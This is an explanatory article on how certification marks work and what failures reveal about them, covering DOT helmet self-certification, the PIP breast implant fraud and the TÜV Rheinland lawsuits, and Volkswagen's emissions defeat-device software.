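# What happens to certification marks after a certified product fails badly

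## What does a certification mark promise, and what does one failure reveal about it?

A certification mark is a sign that a product, service or firm meets a stated standard. Examples include the CE mark on toys and medical devices sold in Europe, the letters DOT on an American motorcycle helmet, the privacy seal at the foot of a shopping website and the organic label on a jar of baby food. These marks all work in much the same way. Somebody writes a standard, somebody checks the product against it, and buyers rely on the result without having done either themselves.

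Certified products sometimes turn out to be dangerous or fraudulent, as the French company PIP's breast implants did. Buyers, courts and regulators then have to work out what the failure implies for other products with the same mark. That depends on what the mark promised, which is often less than people suppose, and on how many other products carry it without trouble.

### Why buyers need somebody else to check

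Some qualities of a product stay hidden from the buyer even after years of use, unlike the colour of a coat or the taste of a meal. A rider who never crashes never finds out whether the helmet would have worked, and a person who fills in a form on a website cannot see where the data goes next. Economists call goods and services like these credence goods, because buyers have to take their quality on trust. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim, who model certification in such markets, cite Darby and Karni (1973) for the definition.

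Hidden quality hurts honest sellers too. If buyers cannot tell a well-made helmet from a shoddy one, they will pay the same for both, and the firm that spent more on the lining earns nothing for it. A credible mark lets that firm charge for the difference. But not every mark leaves people better off. In the model of Creane and colleagues, certification can split a market into certified and uncertified products, and the outcome can be worse overall than with no certification if the checks are costly or inaccurate.

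### Who does what, and who pays whom

A scheme owner sets the rules for a mark and decides who may grant it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2013) defines a scheme in ISO/IEC 17067 as the rules, procedures and management for certifying particular products, processes or services. The scheme owner must develop, document and keep improving the scheme. A certifier checks the firm that wants the mark, called the applicant, and grants the mark or certificate. An accreditation body checks the certifier. A draft revision of the standard, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), has sections on the work that remains after the grant, covering surveillance, control over who displays the mark, complaints and how to close a scheme down.

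The European Commission's *Introduction to Conformity Assessment and Conformity Assessment Procedures* (2009) describes how European product law divides these roles. Lawmakers write the requirements and choose the checks from a fixed list. Each member state has a national accreditation organisation that evaluates certifiers, and the state then designates competent ones as "notified bodies". The manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product and is responsible for it, whoever did the checking. No central EU body grants permission to use the mark, according to *CE marking*, the European Union's guidance page for businesses.

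The applicant pays most of the cost of certification. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer pays for the assessment and, where the law requires a type examination (a check of the product's design before production), chooses the notified body that will do it. The manufacturer must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. Certifiers usually pay for their own accreditation, and a private scheme owner may charge a licence fee for the mark. The person who relies on the mark does not pay any of these costs directly.

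A certifier that depends on fees from the firms it judges is tempted to go easy on them, but there is still a case for letting sellers pay. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) uses a theoretical model to compare certification paid for by sellers, who want to signal quality, with certification paid for by buyers, who want to inspect it. When sellers can buy certification, the market becomes more transparent because buyers learn something even from a seller's choice not to buy it. When buyers pay, the certifier profits from leaving them partly uncertain about quality. Whether real certifiers report accurately is a separate, empirical question, which *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) addresses with evidence largely from health care, education and finance.

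### What somebody may have checked

The word "certified" covers very different amounts of work. The EU's list of conformity assessment procedures is a convenient guide to these levels because each procedure, called a module, has its own letter.

| What somebody checked | How the EU procedure works | What no outsider examined |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the firm's own declaration | Module A: the manufacturer tests, documents and declares | Everything |
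| The design file | Module B, on paper: a notified body studies drawings, calculations and test reports | Any physical product |
| A sample | Module B, with a specimen: a notified body examines and tests an example of the complete product | Whether later units match the specimen |
| The firm's procedures | Modules D, E and H: a notified body assesses the quality system | The units themselves, in the main |
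| Samples from production | Modules A2 and C2: a notified body, or an accredited laboratory inside the firm, tests items at random intervals | The units outside the sample |
| Every unit | Module G: a notified body examines each product, for instance each turbine | Dangers that the requirements leave out |

Module B covers only design, so a production module always follows it. In some production modules, the manufacturer does all the checking.

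People easily mistake checks on a firm's procedures for tests of its products. Under the EU rules, a firm's quality system is presumed to be good enough if it conforms to ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management. A management-system certificate of this kind records that a firm follows set procedures. A firm can follow its procedures and still make something dangerous if the procedures are wrong, and a dishonest firm can show an inspector procedures that it later abandons.

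The European Commission calls these routes "equivalent from a legal point of view but not technically identical", and all of them lead to the same CE mark. A four-digit number beside the mark identifies a notified body, but the manufacturer may not add it if that body examined only the design. If an outside body approved a product's design but none checked its production, the product can therefore look exactly like one that its maker simply declared compliant. Buyers cannot count on seeing the file either, because under European Union Decision 768/2008 the notified body may release its report on a type examination only with the manufacturer's agreement. The manufacturer also vouches for the product only as it stood when it went on the market.

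### A motorcycle helmet: certified, and perhaps never tested by an outsider

American motorcycle helmets carry a label with the letters DOT, for Department of Transportation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires the same label to include the word "CERTIFIED". A rider could understandably mistake this for government approval.

In the US, the certification label on a helmet is the manufacturer's own statement that the helmet meets the federal standard. *Interpretation ID 7065*, a 1992 letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, explains the system. NHTSA writes the standard. The manufacturer decides whether its helmets meet it, applies the label and may start selling at once. NHTSA occasionally buys certified helmets and tests them. If they fail, the manufacturer must notify owners and fix the problem free of charge, and it may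 face a fine. The letter contrasts this with European practice, where a manufacturer submits samples for testing and waits for an approval code before the first sale.

The standard has three performance tests. *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Test Procedures* (Bendig and Wietholter, 2026) describes them as largely unchanged since 1973. In the first, the tester straps the helmet to a dummy head, drops it on a flat anvil and on a rounded one, and measures how sharply the head decelerates. In the second, a pointed striker falls on the shell and must not touch the head inside. In the third, the tester loads the chin strap to see whether it holds. None of these tests covers the chin bar or the face shield, so a helmet could pass all three and still have a weakness in either part.

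A contract laboratory tested 167 helmets for NHTSA between 2014 and 2019, and 72 of them (43.1%) failed on performance, according to webBikeWorld's *DOT Helmet Failure Rate Is Now 43 Percent*. In the 1992 letter, by contrast, the agency reported that the vast majority of tested helmets conformed. Helmets may have got worse, or the agency may have learned which ones to suspect. Nothing shows that the 167 were chosen at random, so 43% is a poor estimate of the failure rate for all helmets on sale. The 167 were also few compared with the number of helmets that makers certify for themselves. In *Motorcycle Helmets (Labeling)* (2026), a filing about labelling paperwork, NHTSA expected 3.6 million responses, which gives a rough idea of that number.

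A defective helmet can stay on sale for years with its certification mark. In June 2025 the Micro DOT Helmet Company recalled 19,000 helmets of two models after every helmet tested had failed the penetration test. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E040* (2025) puts the estimated share with the defect at 100%. The company had changed suppliers in 2020 and believed that the defect began with helmets imported in 2021, which would mean that riders had been buying them for about four years. A failed test does not always lead to a prompt recall. Ultimate Motorcycling's *NHTSA Helmet Regulation Is A Failure* (2023) reports that another model failed the impact test in all four conditions (normal, cold, hot and wet) in 2021 and that NHTSA still listed it as "under review", with no recall or order to stop sales on record.

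### Three reputations

A failure like Micro DOT's first damages the maker's reputation. Riders who hear about it will avoid the brand, probably with good reason. A failure can also damage the certifier's reputation, but the American helmet system has no certifier, so only the manufacturer and the agency can be blamed. Finally, it can weaken trust in the mark. A rider who learns that 19,000 certified helmets could not stop a pointed object may stop believing the DOT label on any helmet. Makers who did nothing wrong then suffer a loss that economists call a spillover.

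What went wrong ought to determine whose reputation suffers most. If the maker deceived a competent certifier, the maker deserves nearly all of the blame. If the certifier skipped the work, every other product it passed comes under suspicion, but products passed by its rivals do not. If everyone followed the rules and the product still hurt people, the rules are at fault and the mark deserves less trust. Buyers often cannot make these distinctions. Few shoppers could name the notified body identified by the four-digit number beside a CE mark, so they are likely to see a certifier's failure as a failure of the mark.

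The Netherlands Court of Audit warned in *Products sold on the European market* (2017) that the CE mark does not guarantee safety. It counted an average of 800 notifications a year across Europe of CE-marked products that did not meet EU requirements. It attributed the problem partly to manufacturers' weak incentives to follow complicated rules, and partly to uneven supervision. National authorities differ in how strictly they supervise, while sellers in the single market can choose which country to sell in.

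Counterfeit marks harm a certification scheme in a different way, because nobody in the scheme approved the product. In October 2026, Peter Feldman, acting chairman of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, warned that counterfeits mislead consumers and disadvantage firms that pay for real testing, according to EconoTimes' *CPSC Casts Counterfeit Safety Marks as a Trade Fraud Risk*.

### How much one failure should change a buyer's mind

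Suppose there are only two kinds of certifier. A careful one lets through 1 dangerous product in 1,000, and a careless one lets through 1 in 50. A buyer is 90% sure that a particular certifier is careful. With these numbers, which are invented for illustration, we can calculate how much bad news should reduce the buyer's confidence.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

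P(careful | news) = P(news | careful) × P(careful) ÷ [P(news | careful) × P(careful) + P(news | careless) × P(careless)]

Before the news, the buyer's confidence that the certifier is careful, P(careful), is 0.9. P(news | careful) is the chance of such news if the certifier is careful.

In the first case, a tester picks one certified product at random and finds it dangerous. The chance of this is 0.001 with a careful certifier and 0.02 with a careless one. The buyer was 90% confident that the certifier was careful, and that confidence now falls to (0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1), or about 31%.

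Now suppose the buyer hears only that at least one of the certifier's 1,000 products was dangerous. A careful certifier's chance of having no failures is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.368, so its chance of at least one is about 0.632. A careless certifier is almost certain to have at least one, since its chance of having none is below two in a billion. The probability that the certifier is careful is therefore (0.632 × 0.9) ÷ (0.632 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1), or 0.569 ÷ 0.669, which is about 85%. That is only slightly below the original 90%, so the buyer has hardly any reason to act differently.

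The two cases differ in the number of products among which the failure turned up, but both could carry the headline "certified product found dangerous".

| Products certified | Confidence that the certifier is careful, after news of at least one dangerous product |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 90% |

If a certifier has approved 10,000 products, a buyer learns almost nothing from news that at least one failed, because that would almost surely happen whether the certifier was careful or careless. A fuller report can even be evidence that the certifier is careful. If somebody tested all of a certifier's 1,000 products and found exactly one dangerous, the buyer should become practically certain that the certifier is careful, since a careless one would have passed about twenty dangerous products.

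The buyer ultimately cares about the next purchase. Before any news, the chance that the next certified product is dangerous is about 1 in 345 (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02). That chance rises to about 1 in 71 after the random draw, but only to about 1 in 260 after the vague report about 1,000 products.

So a failure means little without the number of products certified. Nobody can call the Dutch auditors' figure of 800 notifications a year high or low without knowing how many kinds of CE-marked product are on sale and how many of them the authorities examined. The helmet tests do come with a total, 72 failures out of 167, but the calculation for a random draw applies only if the helmets were chosen at random, and they may well not have been.

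Real cases are messier than the example. Dangerous products often go undetected, so a clean record may only mean that nobody looked. Failures also come in clusters, because a firm that cheats on one model may cheat on ten, whereas the example assumes that products fail independently. And news of a failure usually includes details. If an investigation finds that the certifier never carried out the check it was paid for, the number of products matters much less, because a careful certifier would hardly ever skip that check.

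### Why a bad name can outlast the people who earned it

The buyer in the example judges one certifier on its own record, but a mark's reputation is shared. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, the economist Jean Tirole (1996) models how shared reputations behave. Each member of a group meets a new trading partner in every period, and the partner decides how far to trust that member. Some members never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who weigh the gain from cheating now against being trusted later. Partners see a member's past only imperfectly, so they also consider the group's past. If everyone's record were fully visible, the group's reputation would not matter, and if no record were visible, nobody would have a reason to protect it. When records are partly visible, bad reputations can persist. Tirole's 1993 working paper traces what follows a single period in which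 cheating is unusually tempting. Members who cheated then have bad records and little left to lose, so they go on cheating. Newcomers are distrusted because of what earlier members did, and if members leave the group slowly enough, honesty does not benefit the newcomers either. Distrust therefore continues after all the original cheats have gone. A one-off crackdown has no lasting effect, because restoring trust takes a minimum number of clean periods.

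Tirole applies his model to corrupt officials and the quality of a firm's goods. It also fits certified firms fairly well, since buyers know the mark better than they know most of the companies that display it. A scheme owner can expel a member it catches cheating, much as an employer in the second version of the model can dismiss a worker who damages the brand. Tirole presented the finding that trust falls more easily than it recovers as an example, and had no general proof of it.

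## What happened to the CE mark after the PIP breast implant fraud?

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, sold nearly a million silicone breast implants between 2001 and 2010. For most of those years it filled many of them with a cheap, undeclared gel. The implants' CE mark was genuine. TÜV Rheinland, the German testing company that was PIP's notified body, had approved the design file and the firm's procedures, and it was still auditing the factory two months before the fraud came out.

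### What TÜV Rheinland agreed to check

PIP asked TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system for design, manufacture and final inspection, and to examine the design file. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, gives the dates. TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. After breast implants moved into class III, the European class for the riskiest devices, PIP also had to submit its design for examination. It did so on 25 February 2004 and received a certificate on 15 March, less than three weeks later.

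Nobody outside PIP had to test an implant. In its own defence, TÜV Rheinland stresses in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that it "never tested the implants" and certified the quality system, as the law required for this type of device. But the law also allowed a notified body to run tests, or have somebody run them, on an unannounced visit to check whether the quality system worked.

Auditors from a sister company, TÜV Rheinland France, carried out the visits or took part in them. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, counts 13 checks at PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010. None of them found a breach of the rules.

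### How PIP hid the gel

TÜV Rheinland announced its visits to PIP ten days ahead, and concealment had become routine at the factory, according to the German surgical journal CHAZ (2012). Staff showed the auditors the declared product, while PIP sold implants with an inferior filling. The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to police that he had deceived TÜV Rheinland for years. The inferior filling was industrial-grade silicone unsuitable for use in humans, according to Euronews (2021).

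PIP's former technical director said the company began using the gel in 2001, but the criminal investigation established that it did so from October 2002. The date later helped to decide which women could claim damages from the certifier.

PIP deleted its purchases of unauthorised gel from its computer records but left accurate records of its purchases from NuSil, the supplier of the declared gel. Those purchases fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants of the model that was supposed to contain it.

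### How the fraud came out, and whom it affected

Doctors noticed problems with PIP implants before any auditor did. Euronews traces the scandal to 2010, when doctors saw abnormally high rupture rates in women with the implants. Inspectors from the French health-products safety agency visited the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the CE file. PIP went into liquidation on 30 March. TÜV Rheinland suspended PIP's certificates and then withdrew them.

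More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*, though an earlier estimate was 300,000. About 30,000 of the women were French. The health ministry advised them to have the implants removed as a precaution, and 18,667 had done so by March 2016, most of whom had no warning signs, according to the legal study *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*.

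The harm to health is harder to establish than the fraud. The French ministry based its advice on the risk of early rupture and the gel's tendency to cause inflammation, and the French medicines agency counted more than 7,500 ruptures. But AFP's *Breast implant victims win payout from German safety body* (2017) reports that in 2014 a scientific panel appointed by the European Commission found no link to toxicity and saw no need for precautionary removal.

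PIP was bankrupt and could not pay these women, and its insurer, Allianz, had limited exposure, so the certifier was the obvious solvent company left to sue. A French appeal court set the policy's limit at €3 million, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported, which would come to €100 for each of the 30,000 French women.

### Ten years of contradictory rulings

The commercial court in Toulon ruled against the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, in November 2013. About 1,600 women and half a dozen distributors had claimed more than €50 million, according to DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013). TÜV Rheinland had to pay €5.8 million in provisional damages while it appealed. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it, finding that it had met its obligations, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. In January 2017 the Toulon court held it liable again in cases brought by nearly 20,000 women.

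On 16 February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the duties of notified bodies. According to the summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, check devices or examine a manufacturer's commercial documents, but it must take all the steps needed to meet its obligations if there are signs that a device may not comply. The EU court also said that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who receive the device. Wery (2017), in *Dispositif médical non conforme*, reads the decision as leaving the main responsibility with the manufacturer while allowing courts to extend it to the certifier.

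In June 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a 67-year-old woman's claim for €40,000, according to DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017). In October 2018, by contrast, France's Cour de cassation annulled the 2015 judgment that had cleared TÜV Rheinland. According to a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, it did so because the Aix judges had failed to ask whether PIP's accounts would have shown the certifier that purchases of NuSil gel bore no relation to the number of implants sold.

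Three French appeal courts then considered the certifier's conduct within five months of one another, and they disagreed.

| Appeal court | Date in 2021 | Was TÜV Rheinland at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Versailles | 14 January | No: it reacted properly to what it knew |
| Aix-en-Provence | 11 February | Yes, with damages for implants from April 2001 |
| Paris | 20 May | Yes, but only from September 2006 |

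The entry for Versailles and the 2006 date for Paris come from *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021), in which TÜV Rheinland welcomed the Versailles decision and objected to the Paris one. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence described its own decision in *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It admitted the claims of 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional payment of €3,000 to each. It did not admit the claims of another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had received the model TÜV Rheinland certified.

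### Two readings of the purchase records

The Aix court reasoned that a notified body has a duty of vigilance, and that the duty is stricter for products already under suspicion, as breast implants were. A vigilant certifier would have checked where the raw materials came from and seen an obvious mismatch, over several years, between the gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the implants PIP made.

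TÜV Rheinland's lawyers replied that a notified body works by sampling. It reads documents, questions staff and follows a few randomly chosen batches. To compare gel orders with implants made, the auditors would have had to pick out the orders for one NuSil product among many raw materials, work out how many implants of one model PIP had made, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. The lawyers argued that this made sense only if something already looked wrong, and that nothing did. They cited the French authorities' report, in which the cumulative rupture rate of PIP's gel implants stayed around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other makers, and rose only at the end of 2009.

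This defence is partly circular. If a certifier need not examine purchase records until it has a sign of trouble, and the sign is in those records, it may never have to find it. The French courts avoided this problem by looking at what the auditors had actually done. The auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department between November 2004 and February 2009, and they told criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of a follow-up check. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault on the purchasing evidence, so it did not need to decide whether earlier incidents, such as a temporary suspension of PIP's implants in 2000, should have alarmed the auditors.

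The same evidence suggested PIP would have been easy to catch. Staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so the courts concluded that an unannounced visit would necessarily have exposed it. Asking NuSil how much it had delivered would also have been enough.

The French reading seems stronger on the narrow point about 2004. An auditor had an obvious reason to ask why PIP bought none of its only approved filling that year while making 20,000 implants, even though reconciling every material with every product is laborious and easy to demand with hindsight. PIP might have had an innocent answer, such as old stock, but the sharp fall in purchases since 2002 would have made that less plausible.

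Outside France, courts have mostly ruled in favor of the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. The company counts more than 240 German decisions dismissing claims, from 20 regional courts and 17 higher regional courts, and says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected them. It also says that the French criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud, in a ruling that became final in 2018. That finding doesn't rule out negligence, because a careless auditor can also be a victim of fraud.

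The German rulings favor TÜV Rheinland but give buyers more reason to doubt the CE mark. If a competent notified body met all its legal duties and still missed the substitution for more than seven years, other manufacturers certified by the same route could have committed the same fraud. If the French courts are right, more of the blame belongs to one certifier, and buyers have less reason to doubt devices that other bodies approved.

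### What the May 2023 rulings settled

On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation decided four of the cases together. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the certifier's liability had been definitively confirmed. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasised that the court had quashed all or part of the judgments from three appeal courts. The judgment in the Aix case partly supports both accounts. The court let stand the findings that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, and those against its French sister company, but annulled the rest, including the order to pay.

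The Aix judges had contradicted themselves. They held the certifier liable for implants going back to April 2001, but found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the auditors should have spotted the mismatch at their visit of 24 to 26 November 2004. The certifier can hardly have caused harm by overlooking evidence that did not yet exist. The court sent the remaining questions to the appeal court in Lyon, whose judgments the parties could appeal again.

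French courts have continued to rule against TÜV Rheinland, though not for every claimant. In January 2024 Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reported a judgment for 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them British. The judges again relied on the mismatch between the amount of gel ordered and the number of implants made, which they dated from 2002. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, cites two Cour de cassation decisions from January and June 2024. Both confirm that a certifier can be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by particular facts, that could have revealed the defect.

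Compensation has grown as courts have moved from provisional payments to individual damages. In early 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Their lawyers expected the decision to serve as a benchmark, and it apparently did, since the 2024 judgment averages just over €16,500 per person.

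### Were other notified bodies any better?

After the fraud, journalists tested the CE mark by applying for approval of products that no careful certifier should pass. In 2012 the BMJ, a British medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph invented a manufacturer and a metal-on-metal hip implant, and submitted a file describing a design much like one already recalled for harming patients. They found a notified body prepared to approve it. In 2014 the Dutch television programme Radar presented the netting from a bag of mandarins as a surgical mesh for women with pelvic prolapse, and found certifiers willing to take it towards a CE mark.

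Neither product reached a patient, so these tests measured certifiers' willingness to approve the products rather than finished approvals. The reporters were also looking for weak certifiers, so their results don't show what share of notified bodies would have behaved this way. The weakest certifier still matters more to the CE mark than the average one, because approval from any notified body opens the whole European market. Manufacturers choose their own notified body, and a dishonest firm would look for a lax one much as the journalists did.

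### Repairs, and what they cost

European device law was already being reformed when the PIP scandal broke, but the German article *Die Medical Device Regulation nach Geltungsbeginn* calls the scandal a major catalyst. Several of the new rules correspond closely to what went wrong at PIP.

In September 2013 the European Commission ruled that before a national authority could designate a notified body for medical devices, assessors from the Commission and from other member states had to join the assessment. On the same day it issued a non-binding recommendation that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years and compare the quantity of crucial raw materials with the quantity of finished products.

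The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, turned much of this into law. Every notified body had to apply for designation again, under stricter requirements. Unannounced audits became compulsory, but the minimum frequency fell from one every three years to one every five. For class III devices, follow-up checks must include, where appropriate, a check that quantities of materials match quantities of finished devices, which nobody checked at PIP. Manufacturers must have enough financial cover for their potential liability, and patients receive a card identifying their implant. Such a card might have let many of the 6,205 women whom the Aix court turned away prove which model they had.

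PIP used the undeclared gel for nearly seven and a half years, from October 2002 to March 2010. An unannounced audit every five years would have guaranteed at least one surprise visit in that time, and one every three years at least two. But under the five-year rule, the fraud could still have run for almost five years before the first visit.

The stricter rules also reduced the number of certifiers. Europe had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices when the scandal broke. When the Regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 were designated under it. Manufacturers needed new certificates even for devices that had been on sale for years, and only these few bodies could issue them. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates. The number of notified bodies had recovered to around 50 by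 2025.

In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for recertifying devices, because hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had time to recertify. Certificates issued under the old directives had been due to lapse by May 2024. They could now remain valid until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others, if the manufacturer had applied for a new certificate in time and the device posed no unacceptable risk. Some devices could therefore stay on sale under the pre-reform rules until nearly 19 years after PIP's fraud came out.

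In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision to make the rules simpler and cheaper to follow. Among other changes, it would replace the fixed five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews. Both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must adopt a text before it becomes law. Dropping the limit would ease the queue, but it would also remove a fixed date on which a manufacturer has to satisfy its notified body again. That safeguard did little good in PIP's case, since TÜV Rheinland renewed its approval of the company's quality system in 2004 and 2007, during the fraud.

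### The mark stayed, and so did the certifier

The CE mark kept its legal role after the fraud. *Dispositifs médicaux* (2023), an article in the independent French medical journal *Prescrire*, explains that a device needs the mark to enter the European market. A surgeon who lost faith in the mark after 2010 could not switch to implants with a better one, and a manufacturer could not leave the scheme and still sell in Europe. Sales of CE-marked implants are therefore weak evidence of trust in it, since they would have continued as long as patients wanted surgery, even if every surgeon thought the mark worthless.

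Some surgeons felt betrayed. Mario Ceravolo, deputy head of an association of Italian aesthetic doctors, complained that a product with the CE label had tricked them. Thousands of French women had their implants removed without any warning sign, but they were responding to official advice about one brand, so their decisions don't show what they thought of the CE mark.

TÜV Rheinland has continued to grow. Its *2025 Annual Results* (2026) reports revenue of €2.98 billion, up 9.7% in a year, and quotes its chief executive calling trust the company's "strongest growth driver". The group tests and certifies many things besides medical devices, and it might have grown faster without the scandal. Still, the damages have been small relative to its revenue. The January 2024 award of just over €10 million equals about 0.3% of 2025 revenue. If all 13,456 women whose claims the Aix court admitted in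 2021 received the average of €16,555, the total would be about €223 million, or 7.5% of one year's revenue.

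## What happened to emissions approval after Volkswagen's cheating was exposed?

Before a new car model can go on sale in the European Union, a national authority must give it type approval, based on tests of sample vehicles. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a certificate of conformity. Volkswagen obtained both for diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during that test. In September 2015 it admitted that 11 million vehicles worldwide had this software, which regulators call a defeat device. Unlike PIP's implants, which nobody outside the company had to test, Volkswagen's cars had passed laboratory tests.

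### How the software recognised a test

Volkswagen cheated on tests for nitrogen oxides (NOx), harmful gases that form when fuel burns in air. In the official test, a driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds called a driving cycle. The main American cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. The European cycle in force at the time took 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres. Regulators publish these cycles so that any laboratory can repeat the test and every maker faces the same one. But a maker that knows the exact conditions can also program a car to recognise them, as Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It*.

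Carmakers had reasons to want the emissions controls off. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces NOx but produces more soot, which clogs the soot filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the law required 120,000. A catalyst that stores NOx needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clean it.

Contag and colleagues worked out the logic from the software of the engine computer, made by the supplier Bosch, and from Bosch documents that circulate among car-tuning enthusiasts. When the engine started, the software set a variable, misleadingly named the "acoustic condition", to test mode if temperatures and air pressure were within limits. The limits were so wide that almost any trip met them. Coolant could be between −50 and 140 °C, and air pressure only had to be above 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at 2,000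 metres.

The software then looked for evidence that the car was not being tested. It stored several profiles, most of which matched known driving cycles, and each profile had a lower and an upper limit for the distance covered at every moment. Writing d(s) for the distance covered after s seconds, the car still fitted profile i at time t if

lowerᵢ(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ upperᵢ(s) for every s up to t.

Once the car went outside a profile, the software ruled that profile out for the rest of the trip. When it had ruled out every profile, it switched to the settings for normal driving. From 2009 Volkswagen's software had ten profiles instead of seven, and three of them also required the steering wheel to stay within 20 degrees of straight ahead, as it would in a test on rollers, where the car doesn't turn corners.

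The design allowed the software to mistake an ordinary trip for a test, which only made the car run clean for longer than Volkswagen wanted. But it could not allow the software to mistake a test for an ordinary trip, because the car would have failed.

Contag and colleagues found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 926 versions of engine software they examined, which spanned eight years. The software came from Volkswagen's repair portal and from tuning sites, so the proportion is a poor guide to the share of cars affected. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X, and strong evidence that Bosch had created both devices and the carmakers had switched them on. General Motors had used a similar trick between 1991 and 1995, when it sold Cadillacs that ran dirtier with the air conditioning on and regulators tested cars with it off.

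### Three cars on American roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on the road. The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them over five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). California's air-quality regulator tested two of the three cars in its own laboratory.

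| Car | How it controlled NOx | In the regulator's laboratory | On the five routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Storage catalyst | About half the US limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Urea injected into the exhaust | Under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea injected into the exhaust | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. They had also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions. On a further trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, Car B averaged six times the limit, though it met the standard when cruising steadily on flat motorway.

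Thompson and colleagues did not name the makers, allege cheating or generalise beyond the three cars. The university named Volkswagen in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015). By then the EPA had formally accused the company, on 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the date of the engineers' report. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars in the United States had defeat devices. Those with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, and some with 3.0-litre engines emitted up to nine times the limit.

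### Why the approval authorities missed it

The European system gave carmakers a good deal of control over their own tests. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) explains that national authorities grant type approval, but bodies called technical services do the testing. A European Parliament inquiry had found that makers could choose the technical service, that most tests took place in the makers' own laboratories, and that makers could rehearse many times before the official run. The authorities and the technical services made only the checks the law required, and they earned a significant part of their revenue from fees. An approval from one country was valid in all the others, as with notified bodies and the CE mark.

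This explains why nobody in Europe looked harder, but it does not explain how the cars passed. Cars A and B also passed in the Californian regulator's own laboratory, where the maker had no influence. An honest, independent and well-paid tester running the standard cycle would have passed them too. Testing more cars would not have helped either. The EPA tested an average of 40 models a year between 2009 and 2013, when Volkswagen was already selling the cheating cars in America.

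American law addressed this kind of software by requiring makers to give the EPA a list of every device that altered the emission controls, with a justification for each, according to an ICCT briefing on defeat devices (2016). In Europe, makers of heavy vehicles had this duty but carmakers did not. The American rule made concealment a clearer offence, but it could not reveal a device that the maker left off the list.

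The European Commission's own research centre reported in 2011 that cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. But the European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found that authorities generally did not consider that defeat devices might be the reason, and that most member states ran no extra tests to understand the gap. It concluded that member states had broken their legal duty to enforce the 2007 ban on these devices.

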